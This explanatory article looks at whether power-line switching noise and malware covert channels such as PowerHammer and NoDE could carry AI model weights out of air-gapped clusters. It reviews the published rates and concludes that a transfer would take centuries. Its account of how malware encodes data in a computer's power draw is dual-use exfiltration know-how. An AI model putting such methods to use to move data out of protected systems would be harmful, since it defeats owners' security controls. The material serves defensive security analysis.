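# Power-Line Side Channels and the Theft of AI Model Weights: What Switching Noise Reveals and What Air Gaps and Filters Stop

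## What is switching noise, and why does it carry information?

A power-line side channel is a leak of information through the electrical wiring that feeds a computer. Computer power supplies put a faint high-frequency ripple on the mains. The ripple changes with the computer's workload, and someone with access to the same wiring can in principle measure it. The question is whether a thief could use this ripple to steal an AI model from a secured training cluster, and how far the usual defences would prevent it.

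The thief would be after the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Finding those numbers takes a long and very expensive computation called training. Someone who copies the weights can run the model on their own machines without paying for training or being monitored by the developer, and can retrain the copy to remove its safeguards. The owner still has the original, so the theft may go unnoticed. The files are also large: a trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits.

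One way to protect such a file is an air gap, which means that the protected system has no connection to outside networks. *PowerHammer* (Guri, Zadov and colleagues, 2018) lists the military, critical infrastructure and finance among the users of air gaps. Exfiltration, the unauthorised removal of data, from an air-gapped computer needs a route other than the network. The computer still needs electricity, and its power cable usually joins wiring that other equipment shares.

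### From the wall socket to the processor

A processor runs on direct current at around one volt, while the wall socket supplies alternating current at 100 to 240 volts and 50 or 60 cycles a second. A server converts one to the other in stages. *Enabling Low-Cost Server Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Conducted EMI* (Sen Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, 2023) describes these stages for a typical server (EMI is electromagnetic interference). The current first passes through an input filter that blocks high-frequency noise in both directions. A rectifier, a bridge of diodes, then flips the negative half of each wave so that the voltage no longer reverses. The power factor correction (PFC) circuit raises the voltage to about 380 volts. Capacitors store charge at that level and keep the machine running when the mains voltage passes through zero, 100 or 120 times a second. A converter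 then lowers the 380 volts to 12, and regulators inside the server lower that to what the chips need.

The power factor correction (PFC) circuit protects the grid. With only a rectifier and a capacitor, a power supply would draw current in short, tall pulses near the peak of each wave, when the mains voltage briefly exceeds the voltage on the capacitor. These pulses contain harmonics (multiples of the mains frequency), which heat cables and transformers and do no useful work. The power factor is a number between 0 and 1 for the fraction of delivered power that the equipment uses. It falls as the current departs from the smooth wave of the voltage. International rules require the correction (Islam and Ren, 2018, *Ohm's Law in Data Centers*), so nearly every server has a PFC circuit.

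The most common design contains an inductor (a coil that resists changes in current), a diode, a transistor that acts as a switch, and a controller. Current through the inductor rises when the switch closes and falls when it opens. The controller samples the mains voltage to get a reference wave and adjusts the on and off times so that the average current follows that wave. The current is therefore a smooth mains-frequency wave with a fine sawtooth on top, and this sawtooth is the switching noise. Islam and Ren put the switching rate at 40 to 100 kHz, and Sen Gupta and colleagues give 50 to 150 kHz for commercial servers.

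### How the ripple depends on the load

When a server works harder, it draws current with a larger amplitude. Islam and Ren reason that the current must then rise and fall faster within each switching cycle, which should make the ripple more prominent. Their measurements support this, though the increase is small. For a 495-watt supply, the plotted noise strength rises by roughly 6 per cent as the load goes from about 70 to 120 watts.

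Textbook circuit theory suggests why the load affects the ripple only slightly. The rate at which an inductor's current changes depends on the voltage across it and its inductance, not on how much current already flows. An ideal PFC circuit with a fixed switching frequency would therefore show much the same ripple at half load as at full load. Real inductors lose some inductance as the current rises, and manufacturers design their controllers differently, so the load still affects the ripple, but less directly.

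Sen Gupta and colleagues found that the ripple responded to power differently in servers from different manufacturers. In their Lenovo servers, the ripple grew stronger as power rose. In their Dell servers, its strength did not change with power, but the switching frequency fell almost linearly between idle and full power, by about 80 hertz out of roughly 69,700. In both makes, some property of the ripple tracked the power.

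Islam and Ren say servers normally use a fixed-frequency circuit whose current never drops to zero within a switching cycle. Wang's *Conducted EMI Noise Prediction and Filter Design Optimization* (2016) reports that another design, critical conduction mode, was becoming more common in information technology. Its switching frequency varies widely within each half-wave of the mains and also depends on the load and line voltage, which spreads the noise across many frequencies. Some servers near or above a kilowatt use two PFC circuits that switch at staggered times. According to Islam and Ren, this makes the noise peaks lower but broader, and they think the noise still grows with power.

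In every case, an observer can learn only one quantity from the ripple, a smoothed version of the power that the machine draws. A processor performs billions of operations a second, but the storage capacitors between it and the PFC circuit smooth out rapid changes in its demand. When demand jumps for a microsecond, the capacitors supply the extra energy. The PFC circuit replaces that energy later, along with energy used just before and after the jump. The capacitors blur a great deal, though some faster detail may get past them.

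### How one machine's ripple reaches another's socket

Ohm's law states that the voltage lost along a wire equals the current through it times the wire's resistance. Machines in a data centre share wiring upstream of their sockets, typically the line from the uninterruptible power supply (UPS, the battery-backed source) to the power distribution unit (PDU) that feeds their racks. If that shared line has resistance $R$, Islam and Ren write the voltage at any of the sockets, to a good approximation, as

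$$V_{\text{socket}} = V_{\text{UPS}} - R\,(I_1 + I_2 + \dots + I_N),$$

where $I_1$ to $I_N$ are the currents of all the machines on the line. Each machine's current, ripple included, slightly lowers the voltage at every other machine's socket.

Suppose, for illustration, that a server draws 5 amperes at 120 volts, or 600 watts, with a ripple of 0.1 ampere on top, and that the shared line has a resistance of 0.01 ohm. The main current lowers the voltage by 5 × 0.01 = 0.05 volt, or 50 millivolts. The ripple current produces a high-frequency voltage ripple of 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.001 volt, or 1 millivolt, at every socket on the line. If the server gets busier and draws 6 amperes, the main voltage drop rises from 50 to 60 millivolts. Suppose the ripple also grows by a tenth, to 1.1 millivolts.

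A change of 10 millivolts is harder to use than a change of a tenth of a millivolt, although it looks easier to spot. Islam and Ren recorded a UPS output that varied by as much as 5 volts, 500 times the larger change in the example, for reasons unrelated to the servers. An observer at a socket cannot tell whether the voltage fell because a neighbouring machine drew more power or because the supply itself sagged. All the machines' main currents are also at the same 50 or 60 Hz, so the observer cannot tell one machine's current from another's.

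The ripple avoids both problems because it oscillates more than a thousand times faster than the mains. Near 70 kHz the supply voltage contributes almost nothing, so the equation above reduces to $-R$ times the sum of the ripples. Power-line communication relies on the same separation in frequency. Islam and Ren mention proposals to send control commands to servers over a data centre's power lines.

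The mains does leave one mark on the ripple. The sawtooth changes shape over the course of each mains wave, and Sen Gupta and colleagues model it as a fast oscillation at the switching frequency $f_p$ multiplied by a slow one at the mains frequency $f_0$. By a standard identity,

$$\cos(2\pi f_0 t)\cos(2\pi f_p t) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[\cos(2\pi (f_p+f_0)t) + \cos(2\pi (f_p-f_0)t)\right],$$

so the noise should appear as two spikes, one just above the switching frequency and one just below. On 60 Hz mains they should stand 120 Hz apart. Measurements on a Dell server showed a pair around 69.5 kHz with exactly that spacing, which is good evidence that the ripple comes from where the theory puts it.

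Small differences between components also give each power supply a slightly different switching frequency. Sen Gupta and colleagues expect the frequency to vary by a few tens of hertz within a production batch, but they measured larger differences. Six Dell servers with the same model of supply ranged from 69,548 to 70,113 Hz, and four Lenovo servers were spread over more than 2 kHz. Someone measuring at a single point can therefore sometimes tell machines apart, and published experiments have used these differences to estimate how much power individual servers draw.

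### What weakens it along the way

The constant $R$ is a simplification. At tens of kilohertz, a cable's inductance also opposes the current, often more than its resistance does, so the true ripple voltage may be well above the example's millivolt. The voltage also depends on everything else on the circuit, so a figure from one building does not apply to another. Levido (2026), in *Power Electronics, Part 5*, stresses that the noise voltage a converter produces varies strongly with the impedance of its supply (its total opposition to current at a given frequency), so test laboratories have to insert a network with a standard impedance to get repeatable results.

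The measuring point's position matters for the same reason. Ripple passes from one socket to another only through the wiring they share. A measuring point close to the UPS shares little wiring with other sockets, so it shows less of the ripple, and the terminals of a perfect source would show none. High frequencies also fade over long distances, which is why Islam and Ren treat noise from the grid as weak background.

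Transformers are a bigger obstacle. The ones in a data centre's distribution units act as low-pass filters, which let the mains frequency through and weaken higher frequencies. Sen Gupta and colleagues treat the wiring below each transformer as an isolated network, and the three phases of a large installation as isolated from one another, so their monitoring scheme needs a separate sensor for every phase of every distribution unit.

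Other equipment on the circuit can divert part of the ripple current, because most power supplies have capacitors across their inputs and a capacitor conducts better as the frequency rises. A 1-microfarad capacitor has an impedance of about 2,700 ohms at the 60 Hz mains frequency but only about 2 ohms at 70 kHz, so some of the ripple current flows through it and never reaches the shared line. The other equipment also adds its own ripples. Sen Gupta and colleagues saw some Dell servers' spikes overlap even when the circuit had only ten machines.

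### Why emission rules leave this band alone

Regulators limit conducted emission, the electrical noise that leaves a device along its cables rather than through the air, but mostly at higher frequencies. The US rule for digital devices, which FindLaw reproduces as it stood in January 2025, covers 150 kHz to 30 MHz. The band was narrower in the Code of Federal Regulations (2000), where it began at 450 kHz. CISPR 32, the international standard for computers and networking equipment, also starts at 150 kHz, according to RF Essentials' *CISPR 32*.

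These rules exist to protect radio reception, and 150 kHz is roughly where long-wave broadcasting begins. They also give designers a reason to keep the switching frequency low. If a circuit switches at 70 kHz, its strongest component and its second harmonic, at 140 kHz, both fall below the regulated band, so the input filter only has to remove the weaker harmonics above. Sen Gupta and colleagues describe that filter as removing frequencies above 150 kHz, which lets noise at the switching frequency escape. Malware can also use frequencies below the regulated band. Guri and colleagues note that their data channel stays below 24 kHz, so it works on computers that comply fully with the US rule.

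The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) issued a specification with limits for the lower band, 9 to 150 kHz, in October 2024, citing urgent market need. IEC's *CISPR PAS 39* (2024) allows 104 decibels above a microvolt (about 158 millivolts) at 50 kHz, falling to 80 decibels (10 millivolts) at 150 kHz. The limit at 70 kHz is about 68 millivolts. These limits are lenient, since just below 150 kHz they permit about five times the voltage that the US rule allows household equipment just above that frequency. On 7 April 2026, IEC (2026) extended its generic standard for equipment in residential locations, IEC 61000-6-3, to the same band. European countries have until 31 May 2027 to adopt the new edition, according to BSI's *BS EN IEC 61000-6-3* (2026).

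Servers probably fall outside these limits, because the generic standard applies only to equipment that has no emission standard of its own, and computers have CISPR 32. The draft third edition of CISPR 32, CENELEC's *prEN IEC 55032* (2025), does not mention mains limits below 150 kHz in its list of significant changes. Voting on the draft closed in February 2026, and in theory that was the last stage for technical changes, as IAMT's *Revision to International EMC Standards* (2025) explains. Even if the limits did apply to servers, the IEC chose them to protect radio reception and communication over the mains, so a power supply could meet them comfortably and still reveal its load to a sensitive instrument.

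### Three different threats

"Stealing data through the power line" can mean three things, and they differ in what the attacker must first get inside the protected system.

Passive leakage through a side channel demands the least of an attacker. A side channel is a physical effect of computing that reveals information nobody meant to send. The attacker only measures the target and changes nothing on it, so they cannot control what the signal contains. Islam and Ren's attacker is a tenant in a shared data centre who wants to know when the neighbours are drawing a lot of power, in order to overload the supply at that moment. A rough total is enough for that. To steal weights, an attacker would need the power trace to depend on the individual weight values, strongly enough to remain detectable despite the capacitors, the wiring and the other machines.

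Malware turns the power line into a covert channel, a hidden path over which malicious software or hardware deliberately sends data. The program already has access to the file and varies the processor's workload so that the machine's power use encodes the file's contents. Guri and colleagues built such a channel. The attacker no longer needs the signal to reflect the weights by accident, but must first get software onto an isolated machine, and the channel's speed then limits how much of the file can leave. At 1,000 bits a second, the faster of the two rates Guri and colleagues report, sending 16 trillion bits would take about 500 years.

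An attacker can avoid relying on the processor's workload by planting a hidden transmitter in the equipment during manufacture, in shipping or on site. The transmitter puts its own signal on the wiring, so it isn't limited to the frequency, strength or low speed of a signal made by loading a processor. However, it needs a connection to the data as well as to the power line, and an inspection could find it. Guri and colleagues describe an earlier example that didn't use power lines, in which a storage device with maliciously installed infrared lights leaked data optically.

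## What has been read passively from power lines?

Researchers first read activity from mains wiring in ordinary homes, as a cheap alternative to putting a sensor on every appliance. In *At the Flick of a Switch*, Patel, Robertson and colleagues (2007) plugged a single sensor into a wall socket and recorded the bursts of electrical noise that switches make when they open or close. A burst lasts a few microseconds. Its mix of frequencies depends on the switch and the wire between it and the sensor, so software trained on labelled examples could tell apart two light switches of the same type. In tests lasting several weeks in one home and a week in each of five homes, the software recognised 85 to 90 per cent of events.

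Because the wiring shapes these bursts, a system trained in one house does not work as well in another. Gupta, Reynolds and Patel's *ElectriSense* instead uses the continuous noise of switching power supplies, whose frequency depends mainly on the appliance. It identified which appliance was in use with a mean accuracy of about 94 per cent across seven homes. *DOSE*, another single-sensor system, infers how someone is using an appliance as well as whether it is on. These accuracy figures need some care because, as Gulati (2021) warns in *Single Point Conducted EMI Sensor With Intelligent Inference for Detecting IT Appliances*, much of the earlier work trained and tested its software on the same individual appliance. It is therefore unclear whether a second appliance of the same model would produce the same noise.

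Enev, Gupta and colleagues (2011), in *Televisions, Video Privacy, and Powerline Electromagnetic Interference*, tested whether recordings from one television could identify a film playing on another of the same model. They played the first hour of twenty films on eight televisions and recorded the electrical noise at another socket. They then searched for a 15-minute stretch of noise from one Panasonic set in the recordings from a second set of the same model. The search found the right film 96 per cent of the time and gave no answer otherwise. In three homes, with other appliances running, it was right 92 per cent of the time and wrong 2 per cent of the time. It also picked out the films when the researchers mixed them into 20 hours of broadcast television. In their tests the noise remained clear several hundred feet along the wiring.

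The signal came from the television's power supply, whose load varies with the picture. Enev and colleagues got poor results from one pair of Sharp sets, whose power draw changed by only 1 watt, from 175 to 176, during a test video. A larger Sharp that gave good results varied by 24 watts on the same video. They trained a neural network to predict the noise from simple features of each frame. Its predictions correlated with the real noise at 0.88, and a network given only the picture's brightness reached 0.73. In a brief survey of other devices, they found that the noise from a desktop computer and a laptop grew stronger during demanding benchmark programs.

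### Neighbours in a shared data centre

Islam and Ren applied the idea to servers by building a small model of a colocation data centre, where tenants bring their own servers and share the operator's power supply. It had 13 Dell servers on one single-phase, 120-volt distribution unit, fed by a UPS in a university server room. Three ordinary tenants had ten servers between them, and a fourth, the observer, had three. The four tenants' power allowances totalled 1,500 watts. For 12 hours the servers followed recorded patterns of demand, two of them from Facebook and Baidu, while Islam and Ren measured the voltage at the distribution unit.

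The ripples fell into three groups, near 64, 66 and 70 kHz, one for each model of power supply. Each of the three ordinary tenants used a different model, so the total strength of each group tracked one tenant's power use. The observer's servers shared a model with one tenant, but the observer knew its own power use and could discount its own ripples. The resulting measurements correlated with the tenants' true power use at 0.98, 0.97 and 0.90. Squaring these correlations shows that the ripples accounted for 96, 94 and 81 per cent of the variation in power use.

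A high correlation does not show how much power a tenant is drawing. One tenant's ripple was weaker than the others' at the same power, so an observer could see that a tenant had become busier but not whether it was drawing 200 watts or 400. The experiment also made the observer's task easier by giving each ordinary tenant its own model of power supply. If two tenants had bought the same model, their ripples would have merged into one group, and the observer would have had to distinguish individual machines.

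In a simulated year built from the 12 hours of data, Islam and Ren's malicious tenant caught 64 per cent of the moments suitable for an overload, though half of the attempts failed. As a check, they tried to find the busy periods from the ordinary mains voltage and did worse than random guessing, as expected given the unsteady output of the UPS.

They also switched the UPS to battery with one server running. The UPS then supplied a crude square wave instead of the smooth mains voltage, but the server's ripple near 70 kHz was still clearly visible. The server and the measuring point were both on the output side of the UPS, so the test shows that the UPS does not drown out the ripple on the wiring it feeds, but not that the ripple passes through the UPS to the building's supply.

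Large data centres use three-phase power, in which three wires carry voltages that peak one after another. In the arrangement Islam and Ren examine most closely, each rack connects between two of the wires, which sorts the racks into three clusters. If the clusters' ripple currents are $I_{ab}$, $I_{bc}$ and $I_{ca}$, and each wire has resistance $R$, the ripple voltages between the wires are

$$\begin{aligned}
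V_{ab} &= -R\,(2I_{ab} - I_{bc} - I_{ca}),\\
V_{bc} &= -R\,(2I_{bc} - I_{ab} - I_{ca}),\\
V_{ca} &= -R\,(2I_{ca} - I_{ab} - I_{bc}).
\end{aligned}$$

A cluster's own current counts twice because it flows through both of its wires, and each neighbouring cluster shares one of them. These equations alone do not determine the three currents, although Islam and Ren conclude that an observer with a rack in every cluster can solve for them. The right-hand sides always add up to zero, so only two of the three equations are independent. If all three clusters produced the same ripple in step, it would cancel and the observer would measure nothing. Servers rarely switch in step, and differences in their frequencies may supply the missing information.

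Islam and Ren could not run the experiment in a real three-phase data centre, so they simulated one. They took three sets of recordings from their 13 servers and made 50 copies of each, varying the load and switching frequency of each copy by 10 per cent. This gave three clusters of 650 simulated servers. The observer's timing was slightly worse than in the single-phase case. The result depends on how well the copies represent a real building, and the simulation covers only servers below a single distribution unit.

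Sen Gupta and colleagues divided six Dell servers between two phases in their laboratory and saw a different set of spikes at each phase's outlets. This is consistent with Islam and Ren's scenario, which needs a measuring point in every cluster. Neither study supports the idea that a whole large data centre can be monitored from one socket.

### Separate readings for ten servers

Sen Gupta and colleagues wanted to give data-centre operators a cheap power meter. An operator who knows each server's power can spread work more evenly, direct cooling to hot spots and notice an overload before a circuit breaker trips. The cheapest commercial option they found was a power strip with a meter on each outlet, which costs about 80 dollars per server. They estimate that their sensor would cost about 20 dollars and could serve every machine on its part of the wiring. Like an eavesdropper's measurement,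 the method doesn't need the cooperation of the machines' owners, so operators of colocation data centres could meter each server even though they usually have no access to the tenants' racks.

*Towards Server-Level Power Monitoring in Data Centers Using Single-Point Voltage Measurement*, by Gupta, Talukder and colleagues, describes the same group's first trial, which used two Dell servers for 18 hours. The average errors in estimated power were 2.4 and 3.1 per cent. For the full study, Sen Gupta and colleagues ran six Dell and four Lenovo servers for five days on one distribution unit in their laboratory and measured the voltage at one of its outlets. They varied the number of busy processor cores to match traffic records from Google, Wikipedia and other sources. The distribution unit metered each outlet separately, which gave the true power for comparison. The average error was below about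 7 per cent for every server.

At 200 watts, a seven per cent error is 14 watts. That is small enough for many of an operator's purposes, but it is more than a tenth of the 120-watt difference between an idle Dell server and a fully loaded one. The errors were larger than in the two-server trial, possibly because ten machines crowd the same frequency band. The two trials used different measuring equipment, though, so the comparison is rough.

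To turn a ripple into watts, Sen Gupta and colleagues gave each server a simple formula. For the Dell servers it was

$$p = A f + B,$$

where $p$ is the power, $f$ is the switching frequency, and $A$ and $B$ are constants that differ from server to server. Over the 80-hertz range between idle and full load, one hertz corresponds to roughly 1.5 watts. For the Lenovo servers, the strength of the ripple took the place of the frequency.

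The operator finds the constants by comparing the ripples with the servers' total power, which data centres already meter. The total can show how steeply each server's power changes with its ripple, but it can't determine each server's $B$, because adding 10 watts to one and subtracting 10 from another leaves the sum unchanged. Separate readings in watts therefore need further information, such as how much each server draws when idle. An outsider with only a socket normally has no meter for the total power, and would be left with something like Islam and Ren's result, which gives the shape of each curve without its scale.

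Sen Gupta and colleagues also tested the effect of distance, using extension cables to put 6 to 50 feet (about 2 to 15 metres) of wire between server and sensor. The ripple weakened with distance for both makes. The Dell estimates got worse, as one would expect, but the Lenovo estimates got better, and the researchers could not explain why. In another test, they switched servers suddenly from idle to full load. The Lenovo estimate rose at once, while the Dell estimate took nearly 30 minutes to reach the new level.

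Sen Gupta and colleagues attribute the delay partly to their simple formula and plan to develop a better one. But half an hour is very long for an electrical effect and is more typical of components warming up, an explanation the researchers did not test. If the Dell circuit's frequency follows its temperature, a better formula might correct for the delay on average but could not easily recover rapid changes in load.

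It is also uncertain how well the method works at scale. Sen Gupta and colleagues calculate that one phase of a 150-kilowatt distribution unit could feed about 200 servers of 250 watts each, twenty times as many as they tested. Some of those servers would probably share a switching frequency. They hope to separate such servers by comparing them with others that run the same application, since their loads should rise and fall together, but they have not tried this. They also acknowledge that tests on two manufacturers' machines cannot establish that the method works in every data centre. Their study is not an independent replication of Islam and Ren's, because Mohammad Islam is an author of both. The household studies, from other research groups, support the general principle but not these accuracy figures.

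### Power use and data content

Islam and Ren recovered the rise and fall of a group's power, and Sen Gupta and colleagues recovered each server's power about once a second. Neither experiment could have revealed what data a server was processing, because the servers were only reproducing recorded levels of demand. Nobody tested whether two jobs with the same power but different data could be told apart. In traces like these, training a model and compressing video would look alike if they drew the same power. When several servers in a chassis share one power supply, an observer sees only their total power.

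Such a trace could still help a rival or a spy, because it might show when a neighbour's machines are busy and when a long job starts or breaks off. But it holds very little information compared with a model. With an error of 14 watts in a range of 120, an observer can distinguish four or five levels of power, or about two bits per server per second. Even if every reading somehow described the weights, collecting the 16 trillion bits of a trillion-weight model from one server would take about 250,000 years. Better instruments would raise the rate, but they would still measure only power.

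In the television experiments, Enev and colleagues identified which of twenty known films was playing by comparing the noise with recordings they had made in advance. They did not reconstruct any pictures. Choosing one film out of twenty takes a little over four bits of information, and they used 15 minutes of noise to do it reliably, whereas the film itself fills several gigabytes. The same approach could perhaps confirm that a data centre was running a job whose power pattern the observer already knew. It could not produce an unknown set of weights, because the observer would already need a copy for comparison.

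Keyboards are an exception, because their data has leaked directly onto the mains. Barisani (2009) describes how this happens with older PS/2 keyboards. The wires in the cable run close together without shielding between them, so some of the signal on the data wire passes into the ground wire. The ground wire leads through the computer's power supply to the wall socket, so an observer at a nearby socket can detect the keystrokes. *Data Leakage Through Power Lines* (Schneier, 2009) quotes a report that researchers had demonstrated this at up to 15 metres. The observer reads the transmitted bits themselves, and Barisani thinks that changes in the keyboard's power use play a minor part at most.

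A PS/2 keyboard sends bits at 10,000 to 17,000 a second, slow enough for the signal to travel along mains wiring. The connections that carry weights between a server's memory and its processors run at billions of bits a second on each wire, and power-supply filters and long cables severely weaken such high frequencies. The keyboard result therefore gives little reason to expect weights to leak in the same way. It does show that a poorly shielded cable can leak data onto the mains independently of the power supply's switching, so engineers need to check for this kind of leak separately.

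## How fast can malware send data over mains wiring?

Malware that sends data by varying the processor's workload needs no administrator rights, because any program may use the processor. The attacker has to get the malware onto the machine, attach a receiver to the building's wiring and collect what it records. The link works in only one direction, so the receiver can't signal that data arrived damaged. The malware therefore has to send extra bits for detecting and correcting errors, which slows the transfer.

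The speed depends partly on how quickly the mains current follows the processor. *Your Noise, My Signal* (Shao, Islam and Ren, 2020) reports that after a sudden rise in processor load on a Dell server, the mains current took 20 to 30 milliseconds to reach its peak. A processor can change its workload in a millisecond or less, so most of the delay comes from the power supply, whose capacitors and controller respond gradually. Malware that signals by raising and lowering the machine's total current can therefore make only a few dozen clear changes a second.

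Noise also limits the speed. The Shannon–Hartley theorem, a basic result of information theory, gives the highest rate $C$, in bits per second, at which a channel can carry data reliably:

$$C = B \log_2\!\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right),$$

where $B$ is the width of the frequency range in use, in hertz, $S$ is the power of the signal and $N$ is the power of the noise. If the range is 1,000 hertz wide and the signal is as strong as the noise, the limit is 1,000 bits a second. If the signal has only a hundredth of the noise's power, the limit falls to about 14. Where the attacker measures can therefore matter as much as how well the malware works.

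### At the computer's cable and at the electrical panel

Guri and colleagues first tested PowerHammer, their experimental malware, with a current sensor clamped around the sending computer's own power cable. They used a desktop, a 12-core IBM server and a Raspberry Pi, a very small computer that draws only a few watts. The desktop sent 1,000 bits a second without errors, but the server sent only 100. About 1 per cent of the server's bits arrived wrong at 200 bits a second, nearly 5 per cent at 333 and 26 per cent at 500. The Raspberry Pi reached 10 bits a second with 4.8 per cent of bits wrong.

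Later papers usually quote the desktop's figure, but large AI models run on servers. At higher frequencies, the desktop's signal had about 30 times the power of the server's. Guri and colleagues do not explain the difference. The server had two 750-watt power supplies, and the desktop had a single 300-watt one. Larger supplies usually contain larger capacitors, which would smooth out more of the signal.

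PowerHammer exceeds a few dozen changes a second because it uses much faster and smaller variations in the current, which the capacitors weaken but do not remove. These variations reached about 20 milliamperes on the desktop's cable. An ordinary desktop draws several hundred milliamperes, and a room full of equipment draws far more, so a signal this small is easiest to read on the computer's own cable.

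Guri and colleagues then moved the sensor to the main electrical panel, where one wire carries the current of many devices. The panel fed a laboratory with several desktops, network equipment, office lights and a television. They tested only the desktop computer there, which sent data without errors at 3 bits a second, with 1 per cent of bits wrong at 5 bits a second, and with 4.2 per cent wrong at 10.

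The signal at the panel was only 0.3 milliamperes. Some of the signal current probably flowed through capacitors in the other equipment and never reached the panel. Guri and colleagues attribute the small signal to the extra noise, but noise hides a signal without making it smaller. The length of the wiring probably mattered little. Guri and colleagues cite a typical loss of 10 decibels per kilometre, which is about 2 per cent of the signal's power for every 10 metres.

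The tests were also very short. Guri and colleagues sent sequences of 200 random bits, which take a fifth of a second at 1,000 bits a second, and repeated each test three times. The results show that the desktop can reach this speed, but not that it could keep it up for an hour, let alone for years, while other machines on the circuit switch on and off.

Guri and colleagues also give a figure of 4,000 bits a second for a variant of the method, but they report no error rate for it, and the figure is doubtful. Their own formula for the variant's speed gives 3,000 bits a second, and their formula for the range of frequencies it needs gives 35 kHz, although their equipment recorded only up to 24 kHz. The fastest rate they can be said to have demonstrated is 1,000 bits a second, because it is the fastest for which they report an error rate.

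Other software on the sending computer interfered with the signal. Word processing, playing a video and backing up files weakened it by a quarter or more. Heavy calculation added so much noise that errors rose sharply, though Guri and colleagues do not give a figure. Running the malware in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that shares real hardware with others, restricted the frequencies it could produce, because the host system kept interrupting it. The malware could then produce less than a third of its normal range, mostly in the part that Guri and colleagues had found too noisy to use.

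Eight years later, PowerHammer's 1,000 bits a second is still the highest rate in a table of nine covert channels in *SPECTER* (Choi, Jung and Yoon, 2026). The others use heat, sound, magnetic fields, radio waves and the power drawn by phones, and the slowest carries as little as 1 bit an hour. The table is a selection and omits Shao and colleagues' system. Choi and colleagues' own channel, which switches USB devices on and off, carries at most 1 bit a second, and they consider it suitable only for short secrets.

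### At a socket in another room

Shao and colleagues call their system NoDE, short for Noise for Data Exfiltration. It is slower than PowerHammer at the cable, but an attacker can receive its signal without going near the target computer, by measuring the ripple at another socket on the same wiring. An office visitor can usually plug something into a socket without anyone objecting.

The researchers tested seven computers in four laboratories and offices in two buildings. The computers were three Dells, an Acer, an Apple iMac and two custom-built machines, all from 2015 to 2018. Most of the tests took place in a room where more than 30 working computers made the wiring fairly noisy. The sender and receiver there were about 55 feet (17 metres) apart.

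All three Dells sent 28.48 bits a second without errors. One of them, a PowerEdge R630, did so over 90 feet (27.4 metres), the longest distance in the study, with the receiver in a different room. Dell sells the R630 as a server, although the study is about desktops. At 90 feet, ones and zeros were less distinct than in the desktop test at 55 feet. Shao and colleagues expect a maximum range of a few tens of metres, similar to that of home adapters that send network traffic over mains wiring.

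The other four computers did worse. Shao and colleagues report effective rates of about 26 bits a second for the Acer and the custom-built machines, which had error rates of 8 to 10 per cent. The iMac reached 15.79 bits a second with 16 per cent of bits wrong, or 9.21 bits a second with 2 per cent wrong.

These effective rates are too generous when there are many errors. Shao and colleagues calculate them by subtracting the wrong bits from the total, but a real receiver does not know which bits are wrong. If a fraction $p$ of the bits arrive flipped at random, the most that error correction can recover from a raw rate $R$ is

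$$R\,\bigl[\,1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)\,\bigr].$$

The Acer's raw rate was 28.48 bits a second, with an error rate of 10.1 per cent. The formula gives 15 bits a second, well below the 25.60 that Shao and colleagues report. By the same formula, the iMac could deliver about 7 reliable bits a second at the faster setting and about 8 at the slower one, which reverses the order of the results. The 28.48 figure from the error-free tests needs no such correction.

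Other programs running on the sending computer disrupted NoDE less than PowerHammer. Word processing and web browsing caused no errors. Streaming a video caused an error rate of 2.3 per cent, copying a large file 3.5 per cent, and training a small neural network on images of handwritten digits 1.67 per cent. The training took about five minutes on a desktop processor, so it is weak evidence of how NoDE would perform on a server full of AI chips. Errors also increased when the researchers slowed the processor, because the malware could then vary the computer's power use less.

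Four computers can share one receiver, since each power supply has its own switching frequency. Shao and colleagues tested four Dells, three of them with identical power supplies, and got error rates of 0, 6.8, 1.1 and 0 per cent. They attribute the worst result to a partial overlap between the switching ripples of two power supplies. In this small trial, each computer sent only one 100-bit message, so 6.8 per cent is about seven wrong bits. According to the paper, the computers sent their messages at different times, so it is unclear how much the transmissions overlapped.

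Shao and colleagues aimed NoDE at desktops in ordinary companies and universities, not at military-grade systems with expensive protection against leaks. The sender and receiver must be on the same building's wiring, because filters usually separate the supplies of different buildings. The researchers say the channel is too slow for large files. They suggest it might carry passwords and financial information, and one of their test messages was "password123".

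### From a virtual machine in a server rack

Islam and Ren, two of NoDE's three authors, also wrote the earlier study of shared data centres, so the two sets of results are not independent. Wolf, Larson and Thornton of Southern Methodist University tested a similar channel in *Data Exfiltration from Network-Isolated Virtual Computing Systems with Infrastructure Mediated Power Analysis* (2026). Their rack held several servers and network switches, all fed by one power supply. They switched a virtual machine on one server between idling and full load, and measured the voltage at a nearby outlet on the same circuit.

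One band of high-frequency noise was strong while the virtual machine idled and disappeared when it was busy. A person could see the change on a screen, whether it happened every five seconds or every second. With three levels of load instead of two, the researchers could no longer tell the levels apart by eye.

Wolf and colleagues conclude that the channel can carry at least 1 bit a second. They did not try to find the maximum speed, so the limit may be higher. The experiment adds to earlier work by showing that one busy server can be detected behind a power supply it shares with others, and that a virtual machine does not block a slow signal, even though it blocked most of PowerHammer's fast ones. However, the receiver was close to a single rack, where detecting the signal is much easier than at a socket elsewhere in a large data centre.

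### How long a whole model would take

The time needed to send a model is the number of bits in the file divided by the rate. For $n$ weights of $b$ bits each, sent at $r$ bits a second,

$$T = \frac{n\,b}{r}.$$

The 16-trillion-bit file assumed so far has two bytes per weight, but a thief could make do with less. Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026), in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, note that developers commonly run models at half or even a quarter of that size. At 4 bits per weight, a trillion weights take up $4 \times 10^{12}$ bits. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so at NoDE's best rate the transfer would take

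$$T = \frac{4 \times 10^{12}}{28.48} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{11}\ \text{seconds} \approx 4{,}450\ \text{years}.$$

The other published rates give the following times:

| Sender and measuring point | Study | Bits per second | Time for $4 \times 10^{12}$ bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desktop, at its own power cable | Guri and colleagues | 1,000 | 127 years |
| Server, at its own power cable | Guri and colleagues | 100 | 1,270 years |
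| Desktop or server, at another socket | Shao and colleagues | 28.48 | 4,450 years |
| Desktop, at the electrical panel | Guri and colleagues | 10 | 12,700 years |
| Virtual machine in a rack, at a nearby outlet | Wolf and colleagues | 1 | 127,000 years |

Most of these times are too short. They assume that the malware sends continuously and that nobody notices the unusual workload. At the panel's 10 bits a second, 4.2 per cent of the bits are wrong, and the malware would need to send extra bits to correct them. PowerHammer's message format also uses about a quarter of its bits for markers and error checks, which would lengthen the desktop's time from 127 years to about 174. NoDE's figure already excludes the markers.

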